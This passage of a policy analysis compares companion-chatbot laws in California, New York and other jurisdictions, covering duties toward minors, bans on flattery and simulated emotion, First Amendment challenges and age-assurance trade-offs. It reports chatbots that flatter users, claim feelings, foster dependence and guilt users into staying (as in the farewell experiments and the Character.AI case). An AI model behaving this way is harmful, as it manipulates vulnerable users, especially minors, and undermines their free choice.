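SB 1119 repeals SB 243's three duties toward known minors, and nothing in its text delays the repeal beyond January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. But the default settings and behaviour rules that replace those duties do not start until July 1. Unless another statute changes this, California's chatbot laws will not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit images during those six months. The crisis protocol and the duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if people could mistake it for a human will still apply. The age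 assurance rule starts in January, six months before most of the protections that depend on it.

Another Padilla bill, SB 300, would amend the same section of SB 243, and its wording could narrow the gap if it became law. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) lists it as pending in an Assembly committee in early July. In practice, large operators have little reason to remove their reminders for six months and then build stricter ones, and New York requires a similar notice. A smaller company that serves mainly Californians might be more tempted to remove them.

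### New York's two laws

New York's 2025 law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, protects users of any age. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to meet the definition. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI has a better argument for keeping ChatGPT outside Article 47 than outside SB 243.

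An operator covered by Article 47 must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if the conversation continues. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

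Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes far more than companion chatbots. A homework helper is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything but homework.

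The law prohibits twelve "unsafe" features. Eight of them concern the appearance of a relationship:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
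- using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
- any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies by regulation

The remaining four cover content that promotes dangers such as suicide or drug abuse, encouragement to keep secrets or avoid help, engagement that overrides safety measures, and sexually explicit material.

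California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep a minor safe, but New York's memory rule has no such exception. This omission is troubling because the rule, read literally, would stop a chatbot from considering that a teenager mentioned suicide yesterday when the same teenager asks a worrying question today. The attorney general can issue regulations and should address this early.

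New York's S9051B also affects adults who have not proved their age, although ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes it as protecting users under 18. An operator may provide the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish that. Until regulations specify the methods, the operator must offer at least two, including one that needs no government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Once an adult has passed the check, the law no longer restricts how the chatbot flatters them or appeals to their emotions.

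The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, recover profits and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text does not define how to count violations. If each affected user counted as a separate violation, a company that provided a prohibited feature to 10,000 minors would face up to $250 million. California's maximum for one negligent violation affecting 10,000 minors would be $50 million.

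### One conversation under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old chats for 90 minutes without stopping. The chatbot tells her it missed her and brings up a secret she told it yesterday.

SB 243 allows all of this if the operator has told her that she is talking to AI. The reminder to take a break comes only after three hours. If the operator does not know her age, it needs to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could be misled.

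Under SB 1119, from July 2027, her session would end after an hour unless a parent had changed the limit. The law does not define how long a break must last, so she might return a few minutes later for the other half hour, or switch to another company's chatbot. Memory would be off by default, so the chatbot would not bring up the secret she told it yesterday unless a parent had turned memory on or the information was needed for her safety. It is less clear whether the law would prohibit "I missed you." The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, but a court might hesitate to treat the phrase as such a claim because it only implies them. Even if the court did, the operator could defend itself by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot to avoid such lines.

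S9051B has no time limit, so in New York she could talk for 90 minutes or all night. She would get Article 47's periodic notices if that law covers the chatbot. S9051B does prohibit "I missed you", because it suggests human emotion and probably a personal relationship. Using the secret would also break its rule on information from earlier sessions, even with a parent's consent. These prohibitions would still apply if she claimed to be 25 and the operator accepted her word.

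### The cost of compliance

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized these objections in July, when the bill still required annual audits and allowed families to seek punitive damages.

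Legislators later removed punitive damages, made the audits less frequent and exempted smaller companies from them until 2032. An operator can also use one assessment for several similar chatbots. Repealing SB 243's rules for minors removed much of the overlap but also created the six-month gap.

These changes address the larger companies' concerns better than those of the startups, which still need age assurance, parental controls and risk assessments if they admit minors. A company can comply more cheaply by excluding minors, since it then needs only to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Some small operators will probably do this, and teenagers would then lose access to some chatbots, which was Newsom's objection to AB 1064.

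The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* asked legislators to let Article 47 work before adding to it. It also warned of unpredictable litigation, because the version it opposed allowed private lawsuits and punitive damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, which removes much of that risk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, acknowledged heavy business opposition but argued that the state had to act to prevent deaths like Raine's.

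### What counts as flattery?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI policy, raised a harder objection to New York's list. She told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot that answers "I prefer the second" has arguably given a personal opinion. If it adds that the paragraph is excellent, it may have flattered her.

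California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" allows deserved praise, but operators must judge how much is deserved. The test in an earlier draft of SB 1119 was instead whether sycophancy was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions. That test addressed the harm legislators were worried about more directly, but proving a violation would have required evidence about the effect on users.

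The European Union's AI Act has a similar difficulty. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Harmless praise for a paragraph would not meet this test. A single "I missed you" probably would not either, even if many such messages gradually made a teenager dependent. The EU's proposed KIDS Act targets design likely to create dependence, so regulators could consider memory, notifications and emotional appeals together. They would still have to show that dependence was likely, and researchers have barely studied how it develops in minors.

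New York's attorney general could reduce the uncertainty without weakening the law by publishing sample conversations and making clear that a chatbot may answer a request for feedback but may not beg a user to stay. S9051B permits such regulations but does not require them, and operators had only about nine weeks between the signing and the date the law takes effect. California's limits on session length and notifications are much easier to follow and enforce, but the evidence that limiting daily minutes helps is weak. The experiments give stronger support to rules against flattery and pressure to stay, which are the hardest to write precisely.

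### Other states

By July 2026, twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. Hawaii's is among the newest, and Colorado's requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, as Eichen and Leong note.

Illinois, Nevada and Utah have laws aimed at therapy chatbots. Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for supporting tasks such as keeping records but prohibits AI from conducting therapy. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. A companion chatbot that comforts users without claiming to treat them could fall outside all three laws.

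## Free speech, age checks and adults' freedom to choose

Most of these laws restrict what a company's chatbot may say, so they are likely to face lawsuits in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. Judges are strictest with content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message, because they fear that officials will use such laws to forbid messages they dislike. A state defending a content-based law must prove that it serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Laws that limit speech regardless of its content, such as a cap on the volume of street concerts, face an easier test.

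Protecting children is a compelling interest, but a state also needs evidence of harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court dismissed the state's studies linking the games to aggression, largely because they showed correlation rather than causation. California could have the same trouble defending Adam's Law, because the research on minors and companion chatbots consists mostly of surveys.

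### What the judge decided in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida first held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' free speech rights in its defence. She noted that the chatbot has no such rights itself, citing a 1983 case about a talking cat. But a seller may defend its customers' rights, as a beer vendor did in 1976 by challenging an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21.

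Conway then considered whether Character.AI's users were receiving speech at all, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She did not hold that the output is unprotected, and the company could have made the argument again with evidence.

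Defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. FIRE, a free speech organization, asked for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) because first rulings on a new technology have lasting effects. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled.

Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media sites moderate posts. Barrett wrote that when a company designs an algorithm to remove every post that supports a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human decision about what to publish. She asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when the company instead tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts those are. Conway thought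 Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that Barrett's examples concern software that sorts other people's posts, while a chatbot writes sentences to a reader. The objection is fair, but Barrett only asked a question, so her opinion gives little support to either side.

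### Speakers and listeners

Megan Garcia argued that output is speech only if it reflects a person's intent to communicate. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents families suing technology companies, likewise said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. For example, the chatbot that told Sewell Setzer to come home produced that message without anyone at Character Technologies deciding to send it.

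The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output. They pointed out that companies shape what their models will say, even if no employee writes a given sentence. They also argued that people use these programs to produce their own speech, and that readers have rights whether or not the writer does. Cass Sunstein, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, argued that an AI system has no free speech rights, but that a government restricting what it says can still violate the rights of people who want to hear it.

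Courts have recognized listeners' rights since at least 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the American readers' right to receive the material, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign authors had rights. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies used the same argument, contending that the changes Garcia wanted would deprive other users of conversations they were entitled to have.

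Listeners' rights are a better basis for protecting chatbot output than the company's intentions. If the output were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned Bloomberg Government that excluding chatbot output from speech protections would "open the door" to restrictions based on viewpoint. States would do better to concede that the output is speech and argue that their rules are narrow enough to be constitutional.

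### Can a state regulate the design instead?

Legislators usually reply that they are regulating a product's design. Conway also distinguished an app's design from the ideas in it. Her examples of design were the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the inability to screen out indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. An age check expresses nothing, but the mannerisms included the words "Uhm" and "Heh", and a companion's affection also consists of words.

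Courts can still block a law that is framed as a design rule. Arkansas banned social media designs, algorithms and features that companies know can cause harm, and a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* quotes his reasoning that a law is content-based if it forbids platforms to push "certain types of content" but not others. In September 2025, by contrast, the federal appeals court that covers California declined to block most of a California law limiting personalized feeds for minors, partly because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how it works.

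One way to apply these decisions is to ask whether an inspector could tell if an operator had broken the rule without reading the conversation. California's limits on session length and push notifications pass this test, although opponents will say that an hour's limit on conversation is still a limit on speech. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions fails it, which is awkward for the states because there is better evidence for rules against flattery than for time limits.

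Consumer protection law avoids part of the problem, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A companion chatbot that tells a paying customer it will suffer if he logs off makes a false statement that helps keep him as a customer. A court could uphold a ban on such statements without upholding a ban on telling a student which paragraph is better.

### Required notices and the lawsuits so far

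The First Amendment also limits what a state can make a company say. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued New York on November 13, 2026, over warning labels for social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group accused the state of making websites "act as its mouthpieces". In a similar suit against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) relied on a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. The argument has already succeeded in Colorado, where a judge blocked a requirement that platforms tell minors about social media's effects on their health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

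A required notice that the user is talking to software should be easier to defend in court. Courts are usually lenient about required disclosures of plain facts about a product, and nobody disputes that a chatbot is software. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companions may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is closer to Colorado's warning because it implies a judgement about harm.

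NetChoice's website listed 27 of its cases in mid-November, and none challenged a companion chatbot law. Another group or a single company may have sued with less publicity, but no court appears to have ruled on whether such a law is constitutional. California's and New York's restrictions on what chatbots say to minors have not taken effect, and challengers often wait until a law's effective date is near.

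### Protecting minors means checking adults

An operator that must treat minors differently has to either check every user's age or give everyone the minors' version, and both choices affect adults. In a complaint against California's law on personalized feeds, NetChoice (2024) cited Supreme Court decisions holding that a government may not impede adults' access to speech to protect children.

The Court made an exception in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025). The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental. A state could use this reasoning to defend age checks before sexual role-play. Age checks before a chat about loneliness would be harder to defend, because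 minors have a right to that conversation.

Checking identity documents is the most reliable way to verify age, but also the most invasive. Some adults have no suitable document, and a company that collects copies can leak them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, some of them submitted to prove age. The danger is greater with companion chatbots because a leak could connect a user's legal name to private conversations about sex, illness or suicide.

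Estimating age takes less information. According to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, OpenAI guesses a ChatGPT user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. An adult mistaken for a minor can take a selfie for a face scan. Ambrose reports that Yoti, a large age estimation service, correctly classifies 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds. But "correctly" here means that the software judges them to be under 25, so a site that relied on this figure would have to ask many people in their early twenties for further proof.

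An age check that mistakes even a small share of adults for minors can affect a lot of people. Suppose a service has 100,000 teenage users and 900,000 adults. A system that correctly identified 99.3% of the teenagers would miss 700. If it also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, 45,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept the restricted version.

### California, Australia and the GUARD Act

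California's phone-based age signal requires the least personal information, since operators don't need to see a user's face or identity document. But nobody verifies the age entered when a phone is set up, so a 14-year-old setting up her own phone can claim to be 30. The state would therefore accept an unverified age from a phone's operating system, even though its draft rules reject an unverified age entered on a website.

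Australia requires age checks based on the kind of material a chatbot can produce. Industry codes that the country's eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Operators must use age assurance before giving anyone access to sexually explicit conversation or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and breaking the codes can bring fines of up to A$49.5 million. An operator whose companion never produces such material can generally avoid checking anyone. Fewer adults therefore face a check, but the codes do little about a companion that follows the content rules while making a teenager dependent on it.

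The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would go furthest. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with them or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The news service Medill reported that the bill would require all chatbots to verify age, so adults might have to prove their age even to ask for a recipe.

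The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026. According to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), the bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote in late June, and no vote has been reported since. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups consider its language too broad. The House has passed a rival package that includes crisis referrals. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House version "toothless".

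### Parental controls instead of bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose, one of its analysts, argues that a ban would cut teenagers off from support when no friend or therapist is available, and would force adults to identify themselves. Parents know their own child's maturity, while a legislature has to choose one rule for every family. The report proposes letting parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps and websites serving age-restricted content would have to obey. Adults would not have to do anything, because the system would treat a user without a flag as an adult.

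This arrangement intrudes least on adults' privacy, but it protects only children whose parents set the flag, and a lonely teenager may not have a parent who is paying enough attention to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, assumed that such controls often fail and asked why. California's strict defaults handle this problem better because they protect minors whose parents do nothing and still let other parents relax the settings.

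Parental controls can also compromise a teenager's privacy. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require a parent's verifiable consent before a minor could open an account. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) also promises tools for parents to "monitor, analyze, and understand" their child's use. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that Congress would prescribe one system of surveillance for every family. Ambrose favours parental controls but shares some of this worry, because a gay teenager could be in danger if hostile parents read the chat logs. An alert about an immediate risk of suicide, which California requires in some cases, reveals much less than a transcript.

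### When Italy acted against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because the chatbot had no real age check and posed risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users around the world found their companions refusing erotic role-play, which some had paid for. They described partners who had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025.

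The case is weaker evidence against regulation than it first appears. Italy's order concerned data and safeguards, and did not require Luka to change adults' companions in other countries. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with Italy. Many users doubt this because of the timing, but either way Luka chose to make the change without warning.

The users' distress was real, however, and it supports both sides. It shows how attached some adults had become to a product that a company could alter at will, but also that taking a companion away can hurt people. New York should take this into account, because from January 1 adults there who have not proved their age could find that a companion no longer remembers them or speaks fondly to them. Operators could soften the change by telling users weeks ahead and letting them save their conversations.

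### China's rules for adults

China restricts companions for adults directly. In April 2026, its internet regulator and other agencies issued final rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on July 15. Providers may not design these services to replace human contact or foster dependence. They must remind people of the time after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

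China's rules on leaving and dependence address the same tactics that De Freitas and colleagues documented, and they protect adults as well as minors. But the rules also require providers to intervene when a user shows signs of extreme distress, which providers can do only by monitoring intimate conversations, and they prohibit content that endangers national security. An American state could require an easy exit without copying the political censorship, although China's example makes Branum's warning about viewpoint restrictions easier to understand.

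### Treating adults as adults

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company should "treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not flirt by default, for example, but an adult who asked for flirtation should get it. A month later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed the feature, partly because it wanted to get better at predicting users' ages first.

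There is a good case for the principle, even though OpenAI profits from it. Adults are allowed to read romance novels, drink alcohol and stay in friendships that are bad for them. A widower who enjoys talking to a devoted companion chatbot each evening harms nobody, and officials cannot know whether he would otherwise phone a friend or sit alone. It would be unfair to stop him from using it because another user became dependent.

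The argument assumes that the adult user is the one choosing. Sunstein, who defends people's right to hear what an AI system says, defines manipulation roughly as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By that definition, manipulation interferes with the freedom Altman wants to protect. In the farewell experiments, for example, the tactics worked on people who had already decided to leave.

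Ambrose replies that people want affirming chatbots, and cites the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. But nobody told the participants that their chatbot had instructions to take their side, so the experiments don't show that people would still prefer flattery if they knew they were getting it.

Ambrose points out that ChatGPT already lets people pick a personality, such as "candid" or "quirky", and an adult who picks a doting one has made a choice that the law should respect. Ending a conversation is also a choice, and a companion that tries to make the user feel guilty for leaving undermines that choice. A harder case arises when a user asks for a jealous partner who begs them to stay. An operator could honour that request if the user can turn off the begging at any time through a plain setting that the character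 can't influence.
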